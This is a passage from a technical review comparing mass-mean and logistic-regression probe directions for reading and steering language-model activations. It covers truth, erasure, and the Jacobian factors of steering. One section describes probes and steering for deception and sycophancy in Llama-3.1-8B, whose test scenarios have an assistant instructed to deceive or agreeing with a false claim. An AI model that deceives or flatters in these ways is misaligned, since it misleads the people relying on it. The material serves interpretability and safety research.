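Marks and Tegmark derived the directions from simple sentences such as "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine" or "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". They then shifted the model's activations along each direction by the distance between the true and false classes. The test statements covered a different topic, the meanings of Spanish words. After two worked examples, the model had to label a new statement TRUE or FALSE. Adding the direction to false statements should make the model accept them, and subtracting it from true statements should make the model reject them.

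The table gives normalised indirect effects, meaning the share of the natural difference between true and false statements that steering reproduced. Each cell lists the effect for the logistic-regression direction first, then the effect for the mass-mean direction.

| Training texts | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 / 0.77 | 0.19 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.58 | 0.99 / 0.89 |
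| Cities, with negated sentences | 0.33 / 0.85 | 0.52 / 0.97 | 0.61 / 0.81 | 1.00 / 0.95 |
| "Larger than" | 0.28 / 0.71 | 0.27 / 0.79 | 0.61 / 0.67 | 0.96 / 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.07 / 0.26 | 0.13 / 0.53 | 0.54 / 0.66 | 1.02 / 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 / 0.70 | 0.08 / 0.54 | 0.18 / 0.68 | 0.46 / 0.27 |

With the city statements, the mass-mean direction had about six times the effect of the logistic regression probe's direction in pushing the 13B model from false to true. The two directions classified the Spanish statements about equally well, so accuracy can't explain the difference. Marks and Tegmark attribute it to logistic regression tilting its direction away from other features that vary in the data.

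Most of the gap is gone in the 70B model. Averaged over the four sets of true and false statements and over pushes in both directions (true to false and false to true), the effect in the 13B model is 0.24 for logistic regression and 0.72 for mass-mean. In the 70B model it is 0.79 and 0.83, and logistic regression has the larger effect in two of the true-to-false comparisons. Some of the narrowing is a ceiling effect, since both methods come close to 1 when the push is from true to false. But when the push is from false to true on the city statements, both effects are well below 1 and still almost equal.

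The gap may shrink with size because truth is a more prominent feature in larger models, so a probe relies less on other features. Marks and Tegmark found that larger models represent truth in a way that depends less on the topic. In the 13B model, for example, true and false "larger than" sentences separate along the opposite direction to true and false "smaller than" sentences, while in the 70B model both kinds separate along a common direction. This explanation is a conjecture, and two models are weak evidence for a trend. The pushes may also have been better placed in one model than in the other. In the 70B model, patching located the summary at the end of the sentence for city statements but not for the Spanish ones used in the steering test.

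The table also shows a second mismatch between reading and steering. Adding "smaller than" sentences to the training data made the probes more accurate on the Spanish statements but cut the mass-mean effect in the 13B model from 0.71 to 0.26. So accuracy is a poor guide to steering even among mass-mean directions.

### A direction that never saw a true or false statement

The last row of the table comes from text that makes no factual claim. Marks and Tegmark had a LLaMA model write passages and ended each one with either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. A direction computed from these passages tracks how predictable a text is. It classifies truth poorly, scoring below chance on some sets of statements. Its mass-mean version still made the 13B model accept false Spanish translations, with an effect of 0.70, close to the 0.77 for the direction computed from city statements.

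This looks like the reverse of the original puzzle, with poor decoding but good steering. The test set explains much of the oddity. Among the Spanish statements, truth and probability are almost perfectly correlated (0.95 in the 70B model), and the likelihood probes did classify these statements accurately. Steering towards likely text might therefore have the same effect as steering towards truth.

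Negated sentences would separate truth from probability. A model assigns quite a high probability to "The city of Paris is not in France", although it is false, and for negated translations the correlation between truth and probability is −0.89. Marks and Tegmark used negated sentences to test classification, but they report steering results only for translations without negation. They list the likelihood direction's success among the questions they could not answer.

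A later replication supports the mass-mean results. In *MURANO*, a paper on a software framework for such experiments, Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026) repeated the steering of LLaMA-2-13B with the mass-mean direction from cities and negated cities. They measured effects of 0.88 and 0.98, compared with Marks and Tegmark's 0.85 and 0.97. They also compared the accuracy of the two kinds of probe, but they did not steer with the logistic-regression direction, so they did not retest the gap.

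### Deception, high stakes and sycophancy

Bajwa and Poesio extended the comparison to three concepts closer to conduct. They tested all three with the same procedure on one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

- *Deception.* The model repeats a true fact under an instruction to be either honest or deceptive. The text breaks off five words before the end, so the assistant could still finish it truthfully or not.
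- *High-stakes awareness.* A user asks for help with something harmless, such as designing a park, or something grave, such as a dam that may fail.
- *Sycophancy.* A professor states a belief, for instance that Bishkek is in Germany, and the assistant either agrees or corrects the error. Cases in which the professor is right and the assistant agrees count as honest.

A text has many tokens, and a probe has to reduce them to one score. Bajwa and Poesio call this pooling and did it in three ways. They used only the last token, averaged over all the relevant tokens, or trained a small attention mechanism that learns how much weight to give each token. They then steered with three directions: mass-mean with averaging, logistic regression with averaging, and logistic regression with learned weights.

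Each test set in the table below differs from the training data. The first number in each cell is the AUC. For the second, the model is asked whether a transcript shows the behaviour, and the number is the normalised indirect effect of a push of one class gap on its YES-or-NO answer.

| Test | Mass-mean, averaged | Logistic regression, averaged | Logistic regression, learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
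| Deception: characters with a reason to lie | 0.65 / +0.13 | 0.71 / −0.02 | 0.66 / +0.09 |
| Deception: same answer, honest or deceptive context | 0.99 / 0.00 | 0.97 / −0.05 | 0.99 / 0.00 |
| High stakes: real conversations | 0.74 / +0.72 | 0.77 / +0.12 | 0.76 / +0.25 |
| Sycophancy: arithmetic | 0.80 / −0.92 | 0.83 / +0.02 | 0.86 / +0.54 |

The gap appears again for high stakes, and it is large. The averaged probe detects slightly better than mass-mean but has only a sixth of its effect. For deception the order is the same, but the effects are small. In the second row, all three directions detect deception almost perfectly, but none of them, including mass-mean, changes the answer. At two class gaps, mass-mean's effect was still only 0.05.

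Bajwa and Poesio describe a "read/write dissociation", in which logistic regression reads best and mass-mean writes best. Their evidence that mass-mean writes best is much stronger than their evidence that logistic regression reads best. The averaged probes differ in AUC by a few hundredths, and mass-mean reads slightly better in the second row.

Sycophancy is an exception to the pattern. Logistic regression with learned weights had the strongest consistent effect, which grew as the push increased. Mass-mean moved the answer the wrong way with a push of one class gap and the right way with a push of two. Bajwa and Poesio suspect that their data and the pooling explain this more than the estimator does. The professor's claim is the same in both versions, and the assistant's replies share a template, so a sycophantic reply differs from a candid one mainly in a single word near the end ("Germany"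 or "Kyrgyzstan"). Averaging mixes that word with the identical words around it, while the learned weights can concentrate on it. In one example, they gave it 38% of the total weight.

This explanation is plausible, but Bajwa and Poesio did not run a test that would check it. The best detector of sycophancy on the arithmetic set was the mass-mean direction from the last token alone, with an AUC of 0.88, and they never steered with it. They left out last-token directions because they steered at every token of the text, while such a direction comes from only one. If this direction steered well, the reversal would have little to do with logistic regression.

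The choice of layers matters too. Bajwa and Poesio chose the detection layer by how well a mass-mean probe separated the classes there, and the five steering layers by where mass-mean pushes had the largest effect. They call this a mild bias towards mass-mean. For steering it could be more than mild, since every direction was tested at the layers where mass-mean worked best. Testing each direction at its own best layers would be fairer. The bias can't have produced the reversal for sycophancy, though, because it works against that reversal.

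It also means that detection and steering often used different vectors. For high stakes, detection used layer 20 and steering used layers 6 to 10, with new directions fitted at each of those layers. The layers overlapped only for deception. Part of the apparent gap between reading and steering with one direction therefore comes from comparing directions from different layers.

Another weakness of the high-stakes results is that the model's unsteered answers separated high-stakes from low-stakes texts rather weakly. Effects are divided by this natural difference, so a small difference makes every effect look bigger. On texts like those in the training data, the mass-mean effect ran from −4.30 when steering two class gaps away from high stakes to +1.57 when steering two gaps towards it. The difference between two probabilities can only lie between −1 and 1, so the natural difference can have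 been at most 0.34 on that scale.

### When the answer moves and the text does not

Bajwa and Poesio's ratings of the steered model's own replies used a scale from 1 (no sign of the behaviour) to 10. In the real conversations, a mass-mean push of two class gaps had an effect of 1.34 on the YES-or-NO question about high stakes and raised the rating of the replies from 1.67 to 2.38. For the characters with a reason to lie, the same push had an effect of 0.35 on the YES-or-NO question and left the rating unchanged at 6.71.

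Steering did raise the ratings in some cases. On texts similar to the training data, the high-stakes rating rose from 4.08 to 7.54. On the arithmetic set, steering by one class gap along the mass-mean direction raised the sycophancy rating from 1.04 to 9.42, while the effect on the YES-or-NO question was −0.92. That steering also made the replies much less coherent, and at two class gaps they were broken and no longer counted as sycophantic.

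Bajwa and Poesio used a different intervention for each measurement, steering only the transcript for the question but the whole prompt and every token the model wrote for the replies. Each rating averages only 24 replies, and nobody compared the ratings with human ones. Still, a direction that changes how a model describes someone's behaviour may do little to change the model's own behaviour.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test, *AxBench*, using only free text. They computed directions for 500 concepts, many of them narrow topics or features of wording, in two small Gemma 2 models. For every concept and method, they tried 14 steering strengths, chose the best one on half of the instructions and scored it on the other half. A language model rated how well each reply expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read as fluent English, giving an overall score from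 0 to 2.

Mass-mean and a linear probe detected concepts equally well, with average AUCs of 0.942 and 0.940, but mass-mean scored 0.239 for steering and the probe scored 0.098. The steering strength was chosen separately for each method, which is good evidence that the gap isn't just due to steering too weakly along the probe direction. The gap was no smaller in the 9-billion-parameter model than in the 2-billion-parameter one, at least in the middle layers, so whatever closed it in LLaMA-2-70B had no visible effect there. Both methods steered poorly compared with asking for the concept in the prompt, which scored 0.894.

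### Probe directions that steer after all

Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, found a case that favours logistic regression. They gave Llama-3.1-8B contradictory instructions, one from the developer in the system prompt and one from the user. For example, one instruction asked for JSON and the other for plain prose. The model usually obeyed the user. A linear probe on the activations predicted with 97% accuracy which instruction the model would follow.

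That most accurate direction was a mass-mean direction corrected for within-class covariance. Steering with it raised obedience to the developer only from 13.2% to 15.6%, and produced refusals and repetition. Balp-Straffon and colleagues then trained a separate logistic-regression probe for each of four conflicts and averaged the four directions. Steering with the average raised obedience to 53.0%. At a strength where the average reached 39.5%, the four directions alone reached 11% to 26%.

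They did not steer with the plain mass-mean direction, which might have worked even better. But the success of the average suggests that a single probe direction contains a usable component and much that is specific to its training data, some of which averaging cancels. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) provides similar evidence from one small model. It compares directions computed from two halves of the same English topics. The mass-mean directions from the two halves agreed at 0.86 and the probe directions at 0.52. For Yoruba, neither kind agreed to a useful degree. The experimenters kept the penalty on the probe fixed and did not look for the layers where probes are most stable, which may have lowered the agreement between probe directions.

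### From truth to moral concepts

The mass-mean direction is probably the better choice for steering a new moral concept in a model of about 10 billion parameters. The results on truth, high stakes and the 500 concepts of *AxBench* all favour it, and they come from different laboratories, models and measures.

The size of the gap is much harder to predict. In LLaMA-2-13B, the probe direction had between 17% and 54% of the mass-mean effect, depending on the statements. In *AxBench*, it had about 40% of the mass-mean score. Gemma's probe direction for intent to harm is a more extreme case, although the averaged probe for deception in Llama comes close. The gap also may not exist in large models. Gemma 4 12B and LLaMA-2-Chat-13B, where the probe directions for harm and utility failed, are both about the size of the smaller model that Marks and Tegmark used. A moral probe direction in a model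 with 70 billion parameters or more might work nearly as well as mass-mean.

The sycophancy case suggests some caution about the texts used to compute a moral direction. If the moral difference between stories is confined to one short phrase, as a difference in motive often is, averaging activations over the whole story may weaken the mass-mean direction. Wu and Shi avoided this in Gemma by using only the last token of the prompt.

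The likelihood direction is a more serious reason for caution, because it changed truth judgments on statements where truth and plausibility coincide, and moral texts contain many similar correlations. Cruel people in short stories tend to do damage, use harsh words and attract the attention of the authorities. A direction for any of these features could change a verdict about cruelty. Experimenters could separate cruelty from these features, much as negation separates truth from plausibility, by using stories in which a spiteful act happens to help its victim or a kind act ruins somebody.

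Whether mass-mean steering works can also depend on the concept. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steered Llama-2-7B-Chat towards 36 behaviours and found that reliability varied widely between them. Steering was more reliable when the activations of the two classes overlapped less along the mass-mean direction. Anyone who wants to steer a moral judgment can measure that overlap beforehand, and high accuracy from a separately trained probe does not replace this measurement.

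## Why can an accurate classifier point away from the direction that matters?

Training a classifier involves searching for the weighted sum of coordinates along which two classes overlap least. Steering requires a vector that changes what the rest of the network uses to compute its answer, and this can be a different vector. For classes with a simple bell-shaped distribution, we can calculate the angle between the classifier's weights and the mass-mean direction.

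### The best weights for two classes

Suppose the activations in each class follow a Gaussian distribution, with means μ⁺ and μ⁻ and the same within-class covariance Σ. This matrix records how much each coordinate varies among texts with the same label, and how strongly the coordinates vary together. The probability density of an activation h in a class with mean μ is proportional to

exp[−½ (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)]

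If the classes are equally common, no classifier can do better than to compare the two densities at h. In the logarithm of their ratio, the terms that are quadratic in h cancel, because both classes have the same Σ. What remains is

log [p⁺(h) / p⁻(h)] = (μ⁺ − μ⁻)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ h + constant

This is a weighted sum of the coordinates of h, so the best classifier is linear, and its weights are

w = Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻) = Σ⁻¹θ

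where θ is the mass-mean direction. Ronald Fisher's linear discriminant analysis of 1936 uses the same weights. Logistic regression also models the log-odds as a weighted sum, and for Gaussian classes with unlimited data it arrives at the same direction, as Marks and Tegmark prove.

The vectors w and θ are parallel only if multiplying θ by Σ⁻¹ leaves its direction unchanged. This happens when all coordinates vary equally and independently, or when θ lies along a principal axis of Σ.

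Where coordinates vary independently, Σ⁻¹ divides each coordinate's mean difference by its variance. A coordinate that hardly varies within a class therefore gets a large weight even if the classes differ only slightly along it. Where coordinates vary together, Σ⁻¹ also uses one coordinate to cancel noise in another. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with two channels of a brain recording. The first channel contains the brain signal plus the heartbeat, and the second contains only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second from the first, with weights (1, −1), so the second channel has as much weight as the first although it contains no brain signal.

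The cosine between w and θ is always positive, so the angle between them stays below 90°. How close it can come to 90° depends on κ, the ratio of the largest variance in any direction to the smallest. The lowest possible cosine is 2√κ / (1 + κ), so Gemma's cosine of about 0.003 would require a κ of at least several hundred thousand. The formula is only a rough guide here, because Gemma's probe had a penalty and used a slightly different contrast. Ratios that large do occur in language models. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) reports that one layer of Llama-2-7B had a variance of 25,570 along its most variable direction and 0.02 along the direction of an unpenalised probe.

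### An example with two coordinates

Consider an activation with only two coordinates. The class means differ by (4, 0.2). The within-class variances are 4 and 0.0025, so the standard deviations are 2 and 0.05, and the coordinates vary independently. The best weights are

w = (4 / 4, 0.2 / 0.0025) = (1, 80)

The classes differ by 4 in the first coordinate and by only 0.2 in the second. The second still separates them better, because its difference is four standard deviations and the first coordinate's is two.

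For Gaussian classes with a boundary halfway between their means, accuracy depends on the ratio of half the distance between the means to the standard deviation, both measured along the chosen direction. This ratio is 2.24 for the weights (1, 80), which gives an accuracy of about 98.7%, and 1.00 for the mass-mean direction, which gives about 84%.

Now suppose the model computes its verdict from the first coordinate alone. Pushing by one class gap along each direction changes the activation as follows.

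| Direction | Accuracy | Length of push | Change in first coordinate | Change in second coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, (1, 80) | 98.7% | 0.25 | 0.003 (0.08% of natural difference) | 0.25 (125%) |
| Mass-mean, (4, 0.2) | 84% | 4.0 | 4 (100%) | 0.2 (100%) |

The probe direction is the far better classifier but has practically no effect on the verdict. Pushing harder along it doesn't help much, because moving the first coordinate by 4 would take 1,280 class gaps and would also shift the second coordinate by 320 units, or 6,400 of its standard deviations. A real network would probably stop working long before that, much as Gemma stopped giving digits.

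If the model instead computes its verdict from the second coordinate, the ranking changes. Moving the activations one class gap along the probe direction now produces 125% of the natural difference, with a push one sixteenth as long as the mass-mean vector. The data, the classifier and its accuracy stay the same. Only what the later layers read has changed, and nobody can determine that from the activations and labels alone.

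### Interference between features

In this example, the quiet coordinate contained a real difference between the classes. Marks and Tegmark describe how a probe can turn away from a feature's direction without such a difference. Suppose a model represents truth along a direction θₜ and another feature, such as the sentence's topic, along a direction θ_f that isn't perpendicular to θₜ. Suppose also that topic varies independently of truth. Each change in topic then also changes the score along θₜ, which Marks and Tegmark call interference. A classifier can avoid this interference by tilting its weights away from θ_f.

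If the topic varies a lot and there is little other noise, the probe's weights have to be almost perpendicular to the topic direction θ_f. When the angle between θ_f and the truth direction θₜ is φ, the cosine between the weights and θₜ is about sin φ, which is 0.87 at φ = 60° but only 0.17 at 10°. The probe therefore turns further from θₜ as θ_f gets closer to θₜ.

The mass-mean direction avoids this problem because topic has the same average among true and false sentences, so subtracting one mean from the other cancels it.

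Marks and Tegmark suspect that interference is common in language models. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features can't all be perpendicular. Many slight overlaps could then add up to a large tilt. But Marks and Tegmark's illustration uses hypothetical data, and they didn't identify any interfering features in LLaMA-2. Their steering results for the 13-billion-parameter model fit the argument, but they also fit other explanations.

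They accept the tilt when the aim is to classify. For test sentences of the same kind as the training data, they scored activations with the tilted classifier, θᵀΣ⁻¹h. This score can be understood by whitening the activations, which means rescaling them with the matrix Σ^(−1/2) so that they vary equally in every direction. In the whitened space, the mass-mean direction is also the best classifier. For other kinds of sentences, they left out Σ⁻¹ and scored with θ alone, since unwanted features may vary differently there.

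### Filters and patterns

Brain researchers had the same problem with classifiers trained on brain recordings. They often took a large weight on a channel as a sign that the corresponding part of the brain was involved in the task. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who relied on these weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

They distinguish between two vectors that belong to the same signal. A *filter* is a set of weights that extracts the signal from the data. A *pattern* describes how the signal appears in the data. If s is the signal, a its pattern and ε everything else, then

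x = a s + ε  and  ŝ = w·x

where x is the measurement and ŝ is the estimate that the filter w gives. To get from the filter to the pattern, one multiplies by the covariance of the data:

a ∝ Σₓ w

Coordinate i of Σₓw is the covariance between channel i and the filter's output. It measures how much the channel tends to change when the extracted signal changes, which is what a pattern should describe. For the best classifier of two Gaussian classes, the conversion gives ΣΣ⁻¹θ = θ. The pattern that corresponds to the best probe is therefore the mass-mean direction. (Σₓ also includes the variation between the classes, but this only changes the length of the result.)

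Another example from the same paper shows the effect of correlation. The class means differ by 3 in channel 1 and not at all in channel 2. The within-class variances are 1.02 and 0.15, and the covariance between the channels is −0.30. The best weights are proportional to (1, 2), so the channel with no class difference gets twice the weight. Multiplying by Σ gives

(1.02 × 1 − 0.30 × 2, −0.30 × 1 + 0.15 × 2) = (0.42, 0)

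and the weight on channel 2 disappears. Somebody who steered with the filter would move channel 1 by 0.6 per class gap, a fifth of the natural difference. Channel 2 would move by 1.2, about three of its standard deviations, although the classes don't differ there.

Haufe and colleagues also ran a simulation with 64 channels, in which they knew the true pattern. The signal made up 10% of the data, and the rest was an unrelated disturbance and noise. Over 100 simulated datasets, the weights of an unpenalised classifier had a correlation of only 0.44 with the true pattern. Penalties raised this to between 0.65 and 0.76. After the weights were converted to patterns, the correlation was at least 0.96 for every classifier. It was also at least 0.96 for the covariance of each channel with the label, which for two classes is proportional to the mass-mean direction.

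To imitate the presence of a concept, an experimenter has to add the pattern that the concept itself adds to the activations. Steering with a probe direction adds a filter instead. The filter's weights are the ones that best detect the concept, so they also include whatever helps cancel out everything else in the activations.

In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) compared two ways of estimating a concept's direction in networks that classify images, the weights of a linear classifier and the difference in means. They inserted artificial features into pictures, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions, and recorded how the activations changed. The difference in means was closer to the direction of the recorded changes in all 13 convolutional layers of one network and on all three datasets, although the classifier weights separated the images better. The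 comparison somewhat favours the difference in means, because the recorded changes were themselves differences between activations with and without the feature. It also measures only how a concept appears in the activations, not whether the network uses it.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) provide related evidence from the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They broke down a probe for true and false statements using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of learned features. Removing the 16 features most closely aligned with the probe's weights changed 6.1% of the model's True-or-False answers. Removing 16 features chosen for both their alignment and how active they were changed 17.6%, which still left most answers the same. The second selection resembles the step from filter to pattern because it adds information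 about how the activations vary.

### Standardisation and penalties

Without a penalty, fitting a probe on standardised activations and converting it to raw units gives the same weights as fitting it on raw activations. The large weights on quiet coordinates therefore don't come from the conversion, which divides each weight by the standard deviation sᵢ. In the two-coordinate example, a fit on raw activations gives (1, 80). If the coordinates are first divided by 2 and 0.05, the fit gives (2, 4), which converts to (2/2, 4/0.05) = (1, 80).

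Standardising matters once there is a penalty on the squared length of the weights. On raw activations, the weight of 80 adds 6,400 to the squared length and the weight of 1 adds only 1, so the penalty falls almost entirely on the quiet coordinate. As the penalty gets stronger, the probe direction turns towards (4, 0.2), and in the limit it becomes the mass-mean direction. On standardised activations, the two weights add only 16 and 4. A large raw weight on a quiet coordinate now adds little to the penalty, and even an extremely strong penalty leaves the direction at (1, 80). Standard software divides by the standard deviation over both classes together, which would give about (1, 32) in this limit, still a poor direction for moving the first coordinate.

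This may help explain why the probe direction was almost perpendicular to the mass-mean direction in Gemma, where Wu and Shi standardised the activations, but much closer to it in OLMo-2, where Reblitz-Richardson did not. The two experiments differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Converting from standardised to raw units also multiplies movements by sᵢ but divides weights by sᵢ. Because a raw coordinate is hᵢ = mᵢ + sᵢzᵢ, a standardised *movement* of (2, 4) becomes (2 × 2, 4 × 0.05) = (4, 0.2) in raw units, which is the mass-mean vector. Standardised *weights* of (2, 4) become (2 / 2, 4 / 0.05) = (1, 80). Multiplying the standardised weights by sᵢ converts the filter to a pattern if the coordinates are uncorrelated; otherwise, the conversion requires the full covariance matrix.

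The conversion, which multiplies the weights by Σ, can give the wrong direction when the classifier is penalised. For a penalised least-squares classifier, Haufe and colleagues derive the weights (Σ + λI)⁻¹θ, where λ is the strength of the penalty and I is the identity matrix. When λ is very large, these weights are already parallel to θ, and multiplying by Σ turns them away again, towards Σθ. In the two-coordinate example, Σθ is (16, 0.0005), which loses nearly all of the real difference in the second coordinate. With two labelled classes, the mass-mean direction can be computed directly from the data, so there is little reason to reconstruct it from a probe.

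The covariance formula also assumes that the classes overlap and that there are enough texts to estimate Σ. Often there are fewer texts than dimensions, as with the moral probes in Gemma and Qwen. A flat boundary can then almost always separate the training texts perfectly, whatever their labels.

On separable data, unpenalised logistic regression has no best solution, because enlarging the weights of a perfect classifier always reduces the loss. The weights therefore keep growing during training, and their direction approaches that of the maximum-margin separator, the flat boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest texts on either side. A penalty stops the growth, and the direction then depends on the penalty's strength. A very strong penalty gives the mass-mean direction, in whatever units the fit used, and a very weak one gives the maximum-margin separator. The probe direction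 that failed to steer Gemma therefore reflects one setting, C = 0.5. Another setting might have classified about as well and steered differently, as later experiments with ridge regression suggest.

Low-variance directions can also get large weights by chance. With n texts split evenly between two classes, the mean difference along a direction with standard deviation σ has a random error of about 2σ/√n. Dividing by the variance σ² gives an error in the weight of about 2/(σ√n), which grows without limit as σ shrinks. Emneby and colleagues prove a similar result for least-squares probes of continuous quantities, but stress that this result doesn't show that penalised probes find what the network uses. Chance alone can't explain Gemma's probe, because a probe that relied only on random error would fail on new events.

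### Erasing a concept

The mean difference also appears in research on concept erasure, which tries to remove a piece of information from activations so that a model can't use it. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved that linear classifiers can't achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess if and only if all classes have the same mean activation. The result applies to convex losses, such as the one logistic regression minimises.

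With a convex loss, a linear classifier can beat a constant guess only if the class means differ. Its average loss on a class is at least as high as its loss on that class's mean. If all classes have the same mean, the classifier makes the same prediction for every class mean, so it can't do better than a constant guess. The proof also shows that if the class means differ, some linear classifier beats a constant guess.

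For a concept with two classes, a projection therefore removes all linearly available information only if it removes the mass-mean direction. Removing the probe direction is generally not enough. In the two-coordinate example, a new classifier would still reach 84% after the direction (1, 80) was removed, because the difference in the first coordinate would be almost intact. If (4, 0.2) were removed instead, the classifier would do no better than chance.

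Belrose and colleagues also derived the erasure that changes the activations least. For two classes, their formula reduces to

h′ = h − [w·(h − m) / (w·θ)] θ

where m is the mean of all activations and w = Σ⁻¹θ. The probe's weights determine how much to remove, and the mass-mean direction determines what to remove. Both vectors have a role, but they aren't interchangeable.

The choice of what to remove can change the conclusions of an experiment. *Amnesic Probing*, by Elazar and colleagues, used an older method that trains a classifier, removes its weight vectors and repeats. For parts of speech in BERT, 20 rounds removed 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still recover some of the information. LEACE removed 17. Erasure had its largest effect on BERT's predictions at layer 6 with the older method and at layer 11 with LEACE.

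None of this proves that adding the mass-mean direction will steer a model. The theorem is about what linear classifiers can recover, and the later layers of a network aren't linear. If the activations of cruel texts lay on both sides of the activations of kind texts, the two means could be equal and the later layers could still separate the two kinds of text. The theorem also doesn't show that the network uses the information. In the two-coordinate example, the verdict could depend on a third coordinate, and then adding (4, 0.2) wouldn't change it.

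A follow-up post on steering by EleutherAI, the research group behind LEACE, considers a variable that the model computes as a weighted sum β·h, with β unknown. The post proves that if this variable predicts the experimenter's labels better than a constant guess, then β·θ is positive, where θ is the mass-mean vector. Adding θ therefore always moves the variable in the intended direction. No other direction has this guarantee.

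Another possible direction in the two-coordinate example is β = (1, −10). This variable is on average 2 units higher in the positive class and classifies about 69% of texts correctly, so it meets the assumption. Adding the mass-mean vector raises it by 4 − 2 = 2 units. Moving one class gap along the probe direction adds (0.003, 0.25), which lowers the variable by about 2.5 units, more than the average difference between the classes.

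However, the guarantee covers only the direction of the change and sets no minimum size, since β·θ can be arbitrarily close to zero. If β were known, the most efficient push would be along β itself.

### When the probe is closer to the concept

The argument so far shows that a probe direction can differ from the direction of the feature it detects, but it doesn't show that the mass-mean direction matches the feature's. In Marks and Tegmark's example, the unrelated feature cancelled because it had the same average in both classes. A confound, a feature whose average differs between the classes, doesn't cancel.

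Suppose a malicious motive raises one coordinate by 1, and this coordinate has a within-class standard deviation of 0.2. Harsh wording raises another, independent coordinate by 3. If 80% of the harm texts and 20% of the kind texts use harsh wording, the class means differ by 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 in the second coordinate. The mass-mean direction is then (1, 1.8), which points more along wording than motive and is about 61° from the motive axis.

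The wording coordinate has a within-class variance of 1.44 because many texts go against the trend. The covariance formula gives weights of (1/0.04, 1.8/1.44) = (25, 1.25), only about 3° from the motive axis. The classifier gives little weight to wording because wording is an unreliable sign of malice, while the mean difference includes it in full. The probe direction is therefore the better estimate of the concept here, and also the cleaner one for steering.

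If every harm text and no kind text used harsh wording, neither method could show whether the model treats harm or harsh wording as malice. Haufe and colleagues make the same point about brain processes that always occur together.

A confound can also make successful steering look more informative than it is. If the verdict depends on any weighted sum r·h of the steered activations, adding the mass-mean vector θ changes that sum by r·θ, which equals the average difference in the sum between the two classes. The normalised indirect effect is then 1 whether the verdict depends on motive, wording or both. The vector's failures are more surprising. In Llama-3.1-8B, it separated honest from deceptive contexts almost perfectly but had no effect on the model's answer. The answer therefore can't have been a weighted sum of the activations that Bajwa and Poesio steered.

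## Why do some directions change the output and others not?

The effect of steering with a vector depends on the later layers, so the same vector can change the answer to one prompt but not another. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) expresses this effect as a product of three quantities and measures each of them.

### From a push to a change in the answer

Let z be the logits at the position where the model answers. If the push v is small, the logits change roughly in proportion to it:

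Δz ≈ J v

J is the Jacobian, a matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary and one column for every coordinate of the activation h. Its entry ∂zᵢ/∂hⱼ is the rate at which token i's logit changes as coordinate j increases. Because the later layers aren't linear, J differs between prompts and between positions in the same prompt.

The model turns logits into probabilities with the softmax function, for which only differences between logits matter. Raising every logit by the same amount changes nothing. The probability pᵢ of token i therefore changes according to how far its logit rises above the average:

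Δpᵢ ≈ pᵢ (Δzᵢ − Δz̄)

where Δz̄ is the average change in the logits, weighted by the tokens' probabilities.

To measure a concept, Shafran and Geva pick a set of tokens that express it. They write r for the vector that has a 1 for each of these tokens and a 0 for all others, so r·p is the total probability of the concept's tokens. Adding up Δpᵢ over these tokens gives the covariance between r and Jv, again weighted by probability. A covariance is the product of two standard deviations and a correlation, so

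Δ(r·p) ≈ σₚ(Jv) × σₚ(r) × Corrₚ(r, Jv)

- *Capacity*, σₚ(Jv), is how unevenly the push changes the logits of the tokens the model might produce. If it is close to zero, the output stays the same whatever the concept.
- *Responsiveness*, σₚ(r), depends only on the context. If the concept's tokens have a total probability of q, it equals √(q(1−q)), which is largest at 50% and falls to zero as q approaches 0 or 1.
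- *Alignment*, Corrₚ(r, Jv), is positive if the push favours the concept's tokens over the rest, and negative if it favours the others.

Suppose someone asks a model whether Tom was wrong to report the tenant's dog. The model gives "Yes" a probability of 30%, "No" 60%, and "It" (as in "It depends") 10%. The concept is wrongness, and its only token is "Yes". The table applies the formula to four cases.

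| Case | Capacity | Responsiveness | Alignment | Change in P(Yes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push raises the logit of "Yes" by 0.2 and lowers "No" by 0.1 | 0.134 | 0.458 | 0.98 | +6.0 points |
| Push has one twentieth of that effect on the logits | 0.007 | 0.458 | 0.98 | +0.3 points |
| Push raises "It" by 0.4 and leaves the others alone | 0.120 | 0.458 | −0.22 | −1.2 points |
| Logits change as in the top row, but "Yes" starts at 1% and "No" at 89% | 0.042 | 0.099 | 0.69 | +0.3 points |

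In the third case, the push has almost as much capacity as in the top row, but it makes the model evasive and slightly lowers the probability of "Yes". In the bottom row, the logits change exactly as in the top row, but the answer hardly changes because the model was already nearly certain of "No". All three factors are lower in this row because each uses the model's probabilities as weights. The factors are therefore not fully independent, and Shafran and Geva rarely found low responsiveness together with high capacity.

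Qwen's moral verdicts show low responsiveness, because steering along the framing direction shifted the log-odds a lot but changed few answers. The formula holds only for small shifts. For an answer that starts at 5%, it predicts that a log-odds shift of 2.03 adds about 10 points, but the true increase is about 24.

### Measuring the factors in four models

Shafran and Geva studied five depths in each of Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. They sampled 50 concepts from the list used for *AxBench* and had a language model complete 304 neutral openings, such as "The main takeaway is", once for each concept and once in an ordinary way. They defined a concept's tokens as those that appeared in its completions but never in the ordinary ones. From the same texts they computed a mass-mean direction and a logistic-regression direction for each concept.

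The paper names two of the 50 concepts, expressions of trust and geographic locations, and neither is a judgment of right and wrong. The experiments also measure how much of a concept's vocabulary appears in running text, so applying the results to moral verdicts is an extrapolation.

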